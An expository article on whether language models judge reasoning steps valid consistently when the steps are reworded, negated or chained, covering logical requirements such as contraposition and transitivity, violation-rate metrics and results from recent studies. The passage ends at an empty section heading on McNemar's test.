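# How consistently language models judge reasoning steps when the steps are reworded, negated or chained

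## What does it mean for a language model to judge a reasoning step valid?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge reasoning as well as write it. Given some premises and a conclusion, a model can output a verdict on whether the conclusion follows. Developers use these verdicts to check mathematical solutions and grade the output of other models. The verdicts might be wrong, but a less familiar worry is that they might be inconsistent, since a model might accept a piece of reasoning in one wording and reject it in another.

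The unit in question is the step: a set of premises together with the conclusion that someone draws from them. For example:

*If Alex finished the race, then Chris finished the race. Chris did not finish the race. So Alex did not finish the race.*

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the questions they put to 29 models with this step: if Alex finished, then Chris finished; Chris didn't finish; so Alex didn't finish. A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This one is valid because if Alex had finished, Chris would have finished too, and Chris didn't. Logicians call the pattern modus tollens. A related pattern, modus ponens, is also valid: if Alex finished, then Chris finished; Alex finished; so Chris finished. Swapping the last two parts gives a step that looks similar but is invalid: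 if Alex finished, then Chris finished; Chris finished; so Alex finished. Chris may have finished when Alex dropped out. This mistake is called affirming the consequent, the consequent being the part after "then".

A model accepts a step when it judges the step valid, and rejects it when it judges the step not valid. The judgment is about whether the step's conclusion follows from its premises, so a derivation with several steps needs a separate judgment for each. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) pairs each conclusion in a derivation with the premises or earlier steps that the human writer cited for it. A derivation can establish its final statement and still contain steps that do not follow from what they cite.

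### Following, being true, being plausible

People often confuse these three, and so do models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, separate the first two, whether a step is valid and whether its conclusion is true. Inferring "whales walk" from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals" is valid, even though the conclusion is false. Inferring "roses are flowers" from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" is invalid despite the true conclusion, because the premises allow roses to be something else that needs water. Each test item is labeled both for whether the conclusion follows and for whether it is believable, so they can see which label a model's answers track.

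Plausibility differs from truth because it comes in degrees, and a plausible statement can easily be false. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes plausibility as the relative reasonableness of events. For example, using a fork is more plausible than eating one. Experiments tend to ignore this distinction. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) counts a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the actual world, so its "plausibility" is really two-valued truth. The race example is useful because nobody knows who Alex is, so neither truth nor plausibility helps in judging validity.

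Rejecting a step also differs from denying its conclusion. Someone who learns only that Chris finished should infer neither that Alex finished nor that Alex didn't.

### What the premises contribute

Judging a step valid doesn't require believing its premises. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) give annotators a chain of reasoning stating that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concluding that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the annotators' instructions still count the inference as correct, because they assess the logic assuming the stated facts are true. Models often reason from a supposition in the same way. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added an invented price to a word problem and found that models frequently computed a total from it, which Madiraju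 grants can be legitimate conditional reasoning.

Many benchmarks for "step correctness" mix truth with validity. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on difficult mathematics, instructs annotators to mark a step incorrect if it rests on an earlier error, even where the new calculation is fine. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or if it does not follow. These rules are sensible for finding bad solutions. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between kinds of error. Suppose a model starts from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 and derives 5x = 9x − 20. That step is invalid, because the last number should be 21. If the model then concludes that x = 5, the new step is valid, but its result is wrong because of the earlier error. A step may also be ungrounded, as when the model miscopies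 a number from the problem.

Standards of validity also differ in how much a step may leave unsaid. In the strict sense that Holliday and colleagues adopt, a valid step stays valid however one understands its non-logical words. "Tom is tall and thin, so Tom is tall" is valid in this sense, and so is modus tollens. "A is to the left of B, so B is to the right of A" is not, because it depends on what "left" and "right" mean. The left/right step is valid under a looser standard, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls semantic entailment. This standard keeps the meanings of words fixed and requires the conclusion to hold in every possible world where the premises do.

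Everyday inference is looser still. If an ambulance took Alex away halfway through a race, most people would use what they know about races and ambulances to infer that Alex did not finish. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) treats such cases as implied entailments, which a reader can reasonably infer only with the help of shared context. You et al. go further and treat entailment as a matter of degree. For example, the fact that Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk might support "Sarah is going for an evening run" to a degree of 0.85.

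A verdict is harder to call wrong when the standard for validity is looser. Human annotators in the study by Jacovi and colleagues reached an agreement of only 0.46 on logical steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judges may also fill gaps without mentioning it. Madiraju deleted a required computation from worked solutions and asked four models, none larger than 26 billion parameters, whether the answer followed. The models accepted the incomplete solutions 78 to 99 percent of the time. "It follows" is a defensible answer when a reader can reconstruct the missing computation. Strictly logical steps like the race example therefore give the clearest tests of consistency, because they have no gaps to fill.

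### Getting a verdict out of a model

The simplest way to find out whether a language model judges a reasoning step valid is to ask it. Holliday and colleagues phrase the race step as a question, "can we infer 'Alex did not finish the race'?", and instruct the model to answer only yes or no. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" made little difference when they tested it on affirming the consequent. Asking whether the form of argument was "logically valid" made a larger difference. Some models accepted fewer fallacies, and some also accepted fewer valid steps.

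A model's yes-or-no answer can reflect a fixed lean towards one answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on steps involving words like "probably" and "must". They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where Yes was correct and questions where No was correct, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above 50 percent. When asked affirmatively, the smallest Qwen3 model accepted nearly every valid step, but also 97 percent of the invalid ones. Such a lean can have several sources, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of an option's position, its label, the answer word and the verdict itself.

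Natural language inference (NLI), a long-established language processing task, uses three labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives the usual definitions in its guidelines: a hypothesis is an entailment if it is definitely true given the premise, a contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if the premise does not settle it. Given the premises of the race example, "Alex did not finish" is an entailment and "Alex finished" is a contradiction. If Chris did finish, "Alex finished" is neutral. A yes/no question groups contradiction and neutral together as "no". NLI separates them, but its labels don't show how close the judgment was, and an entailment label may rest on background knowledge because the task typically relies on common sense rather than strict logic.

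A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Researchers can therefore repeat the question. Holliday and colleagues asked up to 20 times and recorded the share of each answer. Poddar and colleagues drew up to ten answers, took the majority and counted ties as "invalid". A majority vote gives a steadier verdict, but it hides the difference between a six-to-four split and a unanimous answer, which matters when studying whether a model contradicts itself.

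Researchers can also read the distribution directly instead of sampling from it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes how to stop the model just before it picks its first answer token, look up the probabilities of the two permitted answers, and rescale them to sum to one. Rescaling discards any probability assigned to other tokens, which was very little in that study but could be more in others. Holliday and colleagues found that, for OpenAI's models, these probabilities closely matched the answer frequencies from repeated sampling, though not every provider makes the probabilities available. A probability of 0.9 for "yes" describes the next token, and reading it as 90 percent confidence in the step requires a further assumption. The probability the model assigns to the conclusion as a sentence is a different measure, and *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes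 that it depends strongly on the sentence's length.

Finally, developers train dedicated step verifiers, known as process reward models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes taking a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and training it to score each step of a solution. A common way to label the training data is to have another model continue from the step eight times and mark the step correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. The score then estimates the chance of success rather than the step's validity, since a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. In the paper's comparison, a verifier trained on 860,000 examples labelled this way scored 40.1 at locating errors, against 56.5 for one trained on 264,000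 examples with human labels. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) found that verifiers' scores also change under transformations that don't affect correctness.

### When the model may reason first

All of these verdicts can change if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how much the truth of a conclusion influences validity verdicts, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (truth alone decides the verdict). With reasoning, the score fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. In the study by Holliday and colleagues, all 29 models were more accurate when they reasoned first, by 0.2 to 21.5 percentage points.

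Many tests forbid models to reason before answering, so that the answer is easy to extract. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to its lowest level, so their results describe judgments made with little or no reasoning. Today's leading models normally reason at length before answering a hard question, and contradictions between such quick judgments may well disappear when they do.

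Having a model reason before it answers does not guarantee a correct verdict. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the written reasoning often has the same bias as the direct answer and ends up justifying a believable conclusion that does not follow. Written reasoning also makes the verdict harder to measure, because software has to find "valid" or "invalid" in a paragraph of text and token probabilities become less informative. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found systematically higher confidence in the answer tokens than in the reasoning tokens before them, and attributes this to the model having already reached a conclusion. A near-certain "yes" at that point mostly reflects the preceding text. Testing whether the model would reach "yes" again requires having it reason again from the start.

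### Right answers and consistent answers

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. Consistency is how well a model's verdicts agree with one another, whether or not they are correct. An invented example shows how widely the two can differ. Two judges each assess the three patterns from the race, in two versions that differ only in the order of the premises. That order doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows, so a judge should give both versions of a pattern the same verdict.

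| Step | Correct verdict | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | accept | reject | accept |
| Modus ponens, premises swapped | accept | reject | accept |
| Modus tollens | accept | reject | accept |
| Modus tollens, premises swapped | accept | reject | reject |
| Affirming the consequent | reject | accept | reject |
| Affirming the consequent, premises swapped | reject | accept | reject |
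| **Correct verdicts** | | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Pairs that match** | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Judge A is consistent but gets every verdict wrong. A simple explanation is that A reads "if Alex finished, then Chris finished" backwards, as "if Chris finished, then Alex finished", and reasons correctly from there. Judge B is usually far more useful, but whether B accepts modus tollens depends on which premise comes first. A judge that accepted every step would do well on both correctness and consistency, with four correct verdicts and three matching pairs, but its verdicts would not help anyone tell valid steps from invalid ones.

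Accuracy and consistency constrain each other. If two versions of a step have the same correct answer and a judge gives them different verdicts, exactly one verdict is wrong. A perfectly accurate judge is therefore perfectly consistent. A judge that gets 10 percent of its verdicts wrong could give different verdicts on 0 to 20 percent of such pairs. The rate is 0 if its errors always affect both versions of a step, 20 percent if they never do, and 18 percent if they are independent.

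Language models are often consistent even when they are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 varied versions of financial questions and found that 60 percent of the wrong answers were highly consistent across versions. These were exam-style questions rather than inference steps, so the figure may not apply to judging reasoning steps. The odds of error were about eight times higher where answers varied, so consistency was some evidence of correctness, but it cannot replace checking against an answer key.

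Consistency matters in its own right because some systems build on a model's verdicts. Entailer, a question-answering system by Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), assembles explanations from steps that the model itself accepts. Such an explanation is supposed to show why, in the model's judgment, an answer follows. If the model would have rejected one of those steps with its premises in the other order, the explanation depends partly on phrasing and is a less reliable guide to what the model judges valid.

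## What does logic require of a consistent judge, and when is a break not a mistake?

Some combinations of verdicts cannot all be right, so a tester who finds such a combination knows that the judge has made a mistake somewhere, even without an answer key. Researchers mostly test combinations that involve equivalent steps, negation and chaining.

Γ (gamma) stands for a set of premises, and "Γ ⊢ C" means that the conclusion C follows from them. In the race example, Γ contains "If Alex finished, then Chris finished" and "Chris did not finish", and C is "Alex did not finish".

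### Equivalent steps

If two reasoning steps have equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions, meaning they are true in exactly the same situations, then either both conclusions follow or neither does. A consistent judge therefore gives both steps the same verdict. The simplest case is changing the order of the premises in the race example, and another is replacing "Chris did not finish" with "it is not the case that Chris finished".

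Contraposing the conditional is a more drastic change. It turns "If Alex finished, then Chris finished" into "If Chris did not finish, then Alex did not finish", which changes the step from modus tollens to modus ponens. If the two conditionals are equivalent, the verdict should stay the same. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) includes an item that changes from modus ponens to modus tollens. The original gives the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. The reworded version replaces the conditional with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the answer is still yes.

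One can also contrapose a whole step. If B follows from Γ together with A, then "not A" follows from Γ together with "not B". Otherwise Γ, A and "not B" could all be true at once, and B would then be both true and false. Modus ponens leads from the conditional and "Alex finished" to "Chris finished", so a judge that accepts it should also accept the race example. This argument requires only that every sentence be either true or false, so it holds whatever "if" means.

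### Negating the conclusion and negating the question

If the premises can all be true together, a conclusion and its denial cannot both follow from them, so a judge that accepts a conclusion must reject its denial. A judge should reject both when neither follows from the premises, as with "Alex finished" and "Alex did not finish" in the version of the race where Chris finished.

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), defines negation consistency for single statements as the requirement that exactly one of p and "not p" holds. In its example, Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Answering "false" both times would also have broken the requirement, whereas it is often correct to reject both a reasoning step and its negated version.

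The condition about the premises matters because, in classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If we add "Alex finished" to the premises of the race example, both "Alex finished" and "Alex did not finish" follow, so a judge may accept both without making a mistake.

Negating the question is a separate operation, and it must flip the answer whether or not the step is valid. "Can we infer the conclusion?" and "Does the conclusion fail to follow?" are opposite questions about the same step.

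| Premises | Conclusion | Can we infer it? | Does it fail to follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Alex finished, Chris finished. Chris did not finish. | Alex did not finish | yes | no |
| Same premises | Alex finished | no | yes |
| If Alex finished, Chris finished. Chris finished. | Alex finished | no | yes |
| Same premises | Alex did not finish | no | yes |

Some tests ask whether the conclusion is true given the premises, and allow "cannot be determined" as a third answer. Negating the conclusion then swaps "yes" and "no" but leaves "cannot be determined" unchanged. Gu and Chen score their items this way. A script that treated every negation as a swap of "yes" and "no" could not assign a sensible correct answer to the undetermined items.

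### Chaining

The general principle behind chaining, called cut, is that if Γ ⊢ B, and C follows from Γ together with B, then Γ ⊢ C. For example, with a third runner added, the premises might be "If Alex finished, then Chris finished", "If Chris finished, then Dana finished" and "Alex finished". "Chris finished" follows from these premises, and "Dana finished" follows from the premises together with "Chris finished". So "Dana finished" follows from the premises alone, and a consistent judge that accepts the two smaller steps must accept the direct one. Transitivity is the simplest version: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

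*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to the three labels of natural language inference. For three sentences P, H and Z, each of its rules restricts the label for P–Z, given the labels for P–H and H–Z.

| P–H | H–Z | P–Z must be | Example of P, H and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | entailment | Alex and Chris finished; Chris finished; someone finished |
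| entailment | contradiction | contradiction | Alex and Chris finished; Chris finished; nobody finished |
| neutral | entailment | anything but contradiction | Alex finished; Chris finished; someone finished |
| neutral | contradiction | anything but entailment | Alex finished; Chris finished; nobody finished |

The two rules that start from a "neutral" label for P–H are less obvious. If H entails Z and P contradicts Z, then P rules out H, because H cannot be true without Z. P also rules out H if H contradicts Z and P entails Z. In both cases, the label for P–H should have been "contradiction". Li and colleagues also require contradiction to be symmetric, so if P contradicts H, then H must contradict P. Entailment is not symmetric, since "Alex and Chris finished" entails "Chris finished" but not the other way round.

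The four chaining rules exclude only six of the 27 ways to label the three pairs, but a tester can apply them to any three sentences. Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, apply them to the model's own labels, so the test needs no answer key.

### Counting violations

The violation rate is the share of cases where a judge breaks a requirement, counting only cases where the requirement applies. Transitivity, for example, applies only when the judge has accepted both links of a chain. Li and colleagues report this conditional rate alongside a global rate, which counts violations as a share of all cases. After they trained BERT, an early language model, on two large NLI datasets, it broke a chaining rule in 4.5 percent of all sentence triples, but in 14.8 percent of the triples where a rule applied. A judge that picked labels uniformly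 at random would have a global rate of 22 percent and a conditional rate of 50 percent. A model can lower its global rate by avoiding the labels that trigger the rules.

A judge that accepts every step can look good even on the conditional rate. It accepts both links of every chain and also the step from one end to the other, so it never violates transitivity. The table gives the violation rates of three crude judges, assuming consistent premises.

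| Judge | Equivalent steps | Conclusion denied | Question negated | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always says "no" | 0% | never applies | 100% | never applies |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real models can come close to the first row. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments about "all", "some" and "no". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, accepted nearly all of them, including those that modern logic counts as invalid, and scored between 95.8 and 100 percent for consistency. Any test of chaining or rewording therefore also needs invalid steps, to check whether the judge rejects them.

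Gu and Chen use a stricter measure, family consistency. They use five versions of each question and count the family as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly. This measures accuracy as well as consistency, so Judge A from the earlier table, which got every verdict wrong but never contradicted itself, would score zero.

Family consistency also falls below accuracy when the errors are pure noise. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly. If it were equally accurate on every version and its errors were independent, it would get all five versions right 0.989⁵ ≈ 94.6 percent of the time. It did so only 60.3 percent of the time. Dropping the independence assumption doesn't explain the gap, because at 98.9 percent accuracy on every version, at most 5.5 percent of families could contain an error, even if every error fell in a different family. Some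 of the reworded versions must therefore have been harder for the model than the originals.

Chains need a different baseline. Suppose a judge accepts each valid link 95 percent of the time and the valid composite step, from one end of the chain to the other, 90 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it accepts both links in about 90 percent of cases and rejects the composite step in 10 percent of those. That 10 percent is the violation rate, and it equals the judge's overall rate of wrongly rejecting composite steps, whatever its accuracy on the links. A violation rate of 10 percent would therefore be evidence only of ordinary mistakes on composite steps. A more informative test is whether the judge rejects composite steps less often when it has accepted both links. If it doesn't, its verdicts on the links have little connection to its verdict on the whole chain.

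Random sampling adds further noise. If a model answers "yes" to a prompt 90 percent of the time, two runs on that same prompt will disagree 18 percent of the time. For a fair test, researchers should measure this rate before attributing any disagreement to a change of wording.

### When "if" does not contrapose

A violation shows a mistake only if the requirement applies, and for conditionals this is often doubtful. Introductory logic courses use the material conditional, which treats "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and as true in every other case. It is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", because both are false in exactly the same case.

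The material conditional works well in mathematical proofs, but it fits everyday speech poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives an example from the logician Hugh MacColl. If everyday "if" were material, at least one of "if John is a physician, then he is red-haired" and "if John is red-haired, then he is a physician" would have to be true. Holliday and colleagues point out that a material conditional also becomes more probable as its "if" part becomes less probable. But learning that nobody is likely to flip a fair coin doesn't make it more likely that the coin will land heads if someone flips it.

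A popular alternative, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is that "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the closest possible situations where A holds. Contraposition then fails, because A may still be true in the closest situations where B is false. Holliday and colleagues, citing Stalnaker's 1968 work, point out that "if it's raining, it's not raining hard" may well be true, but it doesn't follow that if it's raining hard, it's not raining. The models they tested mostly rejected contraposition, as people do. A benchmark that assumed the material conditional would have marked those answers wrong.

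Conditionals also can't always be chained. In an example from Ernest Adams that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Smith will retire if Brown wins the election, and Brown will win if Smith dies beforehand. It doesn't follow that Smith will retire if he dies beforehand. Most standard logics of conditionals accept only a more cautious rule: from "if A, then B" and "if A and B, then C", infer "if A, then C". This rule blocks the bad inference because nobody believes that Smith will retire if he dies and Brown wins. Entailment is still transitive in these logics, so the chain from Alex to Dana is valid. That chain uses modus ponens twice, and its conclusion is not a conditional.

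How to deny a conditional is just as controversial. On the material reading, denying "if Alex finished, then Chris finished" means that Alex finished and Chris did not. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that the conditional instead contradicts "if Alex finished, then Chris did not finish". But on the material reading, both conditionals follow from "Alex did not finish", so a judge could accept both without contradicting itself. Tests of negation are easier to interpret if the conclusions contain no "if".

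In *Meaning-preserving contraposition of natural language conditionals*, Gomes (2019) argues that many counterexamples to contraposition come from rewording a sentence too literally. For example, "if he comes, I'll leave" should become "if I don't leave, he won't have come". The literal version, "if I don't leave, he won't come", changes the meaning by reversing the order of events. Gomes accepts that some conditionals never contrapose, such as those that mean "even if". For the others, he proposes testing whether the sentence still makes sense with "then as a consequence" or "we can infer from this that" in the middle.

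Adams (1965) gives another practical rule in *The Logic of Conditionals*. An inference to a conditional is risky if learning its "if" part would make us withdraw one of the premises. For example, if we learned that it was raining hard, we would stop believing "if it's raining, it's not raining hard." Whether the race conditional passes depends on why we believe it. Learning that Chris did not finish gives us no reason to drop it if we believe it because Chris was well ahead of Alex, but we would drop it if we believed it only because we thought Chris had finished anyway. A fair test of contraposition should use conditionals with a clear reason behind them, and adjust the tenses.

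### Steps that make a conclusion only likely

A judge can break transitivity without making a mistake. Suppose it accepts a step if the premises make the conclusion at least 85 percent likely. Suppose also that 90 percent of runners who trained all winter finish the race, and 90 percent of finishers collect a medal. The judge accepts "Alex trained all winter, so Alex finished" and "Alex finished, so Alex collected a medal". But it rejects "Alex trained all winter, so Alex collected a medal", because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold.

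The calculation assumes that nobody collects a medal without finishing, and that trained finishers collect medals as often as other finishers. If people could get medals without finishing, the probability could be as high as 0.91, which is above the threshold. If trained finishers collected medals less often than others, it could be as low as zero. Longer chains can fail even when every link is very strong. Under the same kind of assumptions, 17 links of 0.99 each bring the probability down to 0.84.

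The chaining rules for natural language inference hold only if annotators and models take "definitely true" literally, and they often don't. A fair test should state the strict standard in the prompt and use steps that don't rely on unstated assumptions. Alternatively, the tester could collect probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other.

### Generics and their exceptions

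Sentences like "birds fly" are called generics, and they allow exceptions. Given that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it's reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call such an inference defeasible. Adding premises cannot make a valid step invalid, a property called monotonicity. Defeasible inferences also don't always chain, since penguins are birds and birds fly, but penguins don't fly.

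Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. For eight of the patterns, they asked whether we can "defeasibly infer" the conclusion from the generic, whether it would "deductively follow" from the generic, and whether it would deductively follow if the premise said "all". For the simple Tweety pattern, the correct answers are yes, no and yes. A judge that says yes to the first question and no to the second is correctly distinguishing defeasible from deductive inference.

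Models rarely showed it. On the Tweety pattern, their average accuracy was 80.5 percent on the first question, 25.1 percent on the second and 74.8 percent on the third, which means they said yes to each question about three quarters of the time or more. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that models may read "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or may just tend to say yes, and these averages fit either explanation.

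Some of the apparent errors look more defensible. In one pattern, a premise is that Tweety does not fly, so changing "birds fly" to "all birds fly" makes the premises contradictory. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Kirkpatrick and Sterken count "yes" as correct. Models gave that answer 7 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 75 percent for the four patterns whose premises remained consistent. Refusing to draw conclusions from contradictory premises is a sensible policy and could explain much of this variation, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken see as a sign that models treat "all" inconsistently.

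Logicians also disagree about whether defeasible inferences should contrapose. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, argue that they should. If "Sophie is French" supports "Sophie can read French", then "Sophie cannot read French" supports "Sophie is not French". This has a cost, which the race can illustrate:

1. "Alex started" supports "Alex finished".
2. Contraposing, "Alex did not finish" supports "Alex did not start".
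3. Weakening the conclusion, "Alex did not finish" supports "it's not the case that Alex started and left in an ambulance".
4. Contraposing again, "Alex started and left in an ambulance" supports "Alex finished".

The last line is absurd, so we have to give up either contraposition or the weakening of conclusions. Most theories give up contraposition, while Crupi and colleagues prefer to give up weakening. A judge that breaks one of these two principles agrees with a respectable theory. To test for strict logic, it's better to use "all" instead of a generic, ask what follows deductively, and check that the premises don't conflict.

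### Empty terms

Traditional and modern logic differ on whether "all unicorns are hairy" implies "some unicorns are hairy". Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, assumes that the things being discussed exist, so the inference is valid. Modern logic reads the premise as "if anything is a unicorn, it is hairy". This is true even if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorns are hairy. Because of this difference, traditional logic recognizes 24 valid forms of syllogism and modern logic only 15.

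Zang and colleagues built 9,600 syllogisms from the 24 forms, in English and Chinese, half of them with a subject that doesn't exist. GPT-5 followed modern logic every time. It scored only 62.5 percent by the traditional standard because modern logic accepts just 15 of the 24 forms. Other models switch standards. On the English syllogisms about things that exist, Qwen3-8B's scores imply that it accepted about 71 percent of those in the nine disputed forms when it answered directly, but only 6 percent when it reasoned first. Comparing its verdicts across these two settings would show many reversals, most of them due to the change of standard.

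Gemini 3 Pro Preview's verdicts are harder to defend, because neither logic explains its pattern of answers in English. The prompt asked models to consider whether the terms were empty, so a model might reasonably accept the disputed forms when the subject exists and reject them when it doesn't. Gemini did the reverse, and its scores imply that it accepted about 3 percent of the disputed syllogisms when the subject existed and 96 percent when it did not.

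A fair test can avoid the problem by adding a premise that the things in question exist, or by leaving out the nine disputed forms. If it includes those forms without the premise, it should score each model by both standards and check whether the model follows one consistently.

### Which "not"?

"Not" can also mean different things, especially in systems of rules where we treat a claim as false if we cannot establish it. Take two rules: Alex wins if Chris does not win, and Chris wins if Alex does not win. Does Alex win? Two outcomes fit the rules, one for each winner. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, compare four formal readings of "not", which treat such loops differently:

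- On the credulous reading, the answer is yes, because Alex wins in at least one outcome.
- On the skeptical reading, the answer is no, because Alex doesn't win in every outcome.
- On the well-founded reading, the answer is "undefined".
- On the reading called negation as failure, a program tries to show that Alex wins by failing to show that Chris wins. To do that, it must fail to show that Alex wins, so it goes round in circles forever.

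The researchers generated 120 sets of rules, most of them containing loops, and computed the correct answer under each of four readings. When the prompt specified a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. When it didn't, they still agreed with each other on all 120 items, but they followed a policy that matches none of the four readings. They gave a definite answer only if at least one outcome fit the rules and all such outcomes agreed. Otherwise, they said that the answer could not be determined. This policy is coherent, but a benchmark that assumed one of the four readings without specifying it in the prompt would count some of these answers as errors.

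Smaller models had more trouble. Llama3-8B was right on 78 percent of items where the four readings agree, but on 30 to 51 percent where they differ, depending on the kind of item. A test of negation should therefore either specify the reading or use items where every reading gives the same answer. Ambiguity doesn't excuse all of the inconsistency, though. Bao and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which doesn't change the correct answer under any reading. Three open-weight models, including Llama3-8B, changed their answers in 54 to 67 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

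### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Sometimes the logic is clear but the rewording is faulty. "Alex failed to finish" suggests that Alex at least started, while "Alex did not finish" doesn't. In one of Gu and Chen's items, the passive version of "Is the ground wet?" is "Is the ground made wet?", which seems to ask about a process rather than a state. In another, the original question is whether cats are mammals, and the "contrapositive" version asks whether someone who claimed they aren't would be wrong. The answer is the same, but the second question isn't a contrapositive, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model has trouble with contraposition. Gu and Chen checked all their items by hand but did not measure how far independent annotators agreed.

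Negation is a particular problem because it can be unclear which part of the sentence it applies to. "All the runners did not finish" could mean that none of them finished or that some didn't. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) excludes questions with this kind of ambiguity from its benchmark and separately checks each negated version for grammar, clarity and whether the negation applies to the intended part.

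The safest approach is to have people, or at least a different model, confirm that each version of a step follows from the other, and to discard pairs they disagree about. When items come from a formal language, as in the work of Bao and colleagues, a solver can compute the correct answers, but someone still has to check that the English sentences mean the same as the formulas.

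## Does a model still accept a step when it is reworded?

A model usually still accepts a reworded step if the step is short and only lightly paraphrased. Gu and Chen found that models got 94 to 100 percent of questions right after surface rephrasing, such as a switch to the passive voice. Verdicts are much less stable in long problems, and some ways of phrasing the question reverse them almost completely.

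Many changes in wording add no negation and should not change a model's verdict on a step. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing entailment judgments, reorders the premises, repeats one, joins two with "and", or splits a joined premise in two. A tester can also swap in synonyms or nonsense words, or change only the question about the step.

### Errors due to wording and other errors

A model may misjudge a problem because it reasoned badly or because of how the problem was worded. To separate these causes, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) proposed a measure called paraphrastic consistency in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* It is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong.

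Suppose a model gets a share θ of a problem's paraphrases right. It then gets two random paraphrases both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Paraphrastic consistency is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems.

Two models with 80 percent accuracy can differ widely in consistency, the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. A model that gets every paraphrase right for 80 percent of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest has a consistency of 1, and none of its errors depend on wording. A model that gets four out of five paraphrases right for every problem has a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and all of its errors depend on wording. For models in between, the share of the variation in correctness that comes from wording is the average of θ(1 − θ) across problems divided by A(1 − A), where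 θ is the fraction of a problem's paraphrases the model gets right and A is its overall accuracy.

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense problems. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the model must judge whether learning that the ball fell in the gutter makes a strike more or less likely. RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on such problems, was 78 to 88 percent accurate and 86 to 92 percent consistent, depending on the dataset. By the formula above, wording accounted for roughly 38 to 45 percent of the variation in whether it was right. A version of GPT-3 was about as consistent, but its accuracy was close to chance.

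These figures probably overstate the effect of pure rewording, because the paraphrases only had to preserve the correct answer. For example, "the man saved 10% with a coupon" counted as a paraphrase of "the man got a discount". RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases were more varied, so newer tests that use a language model for the rewording may be too easy.

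### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

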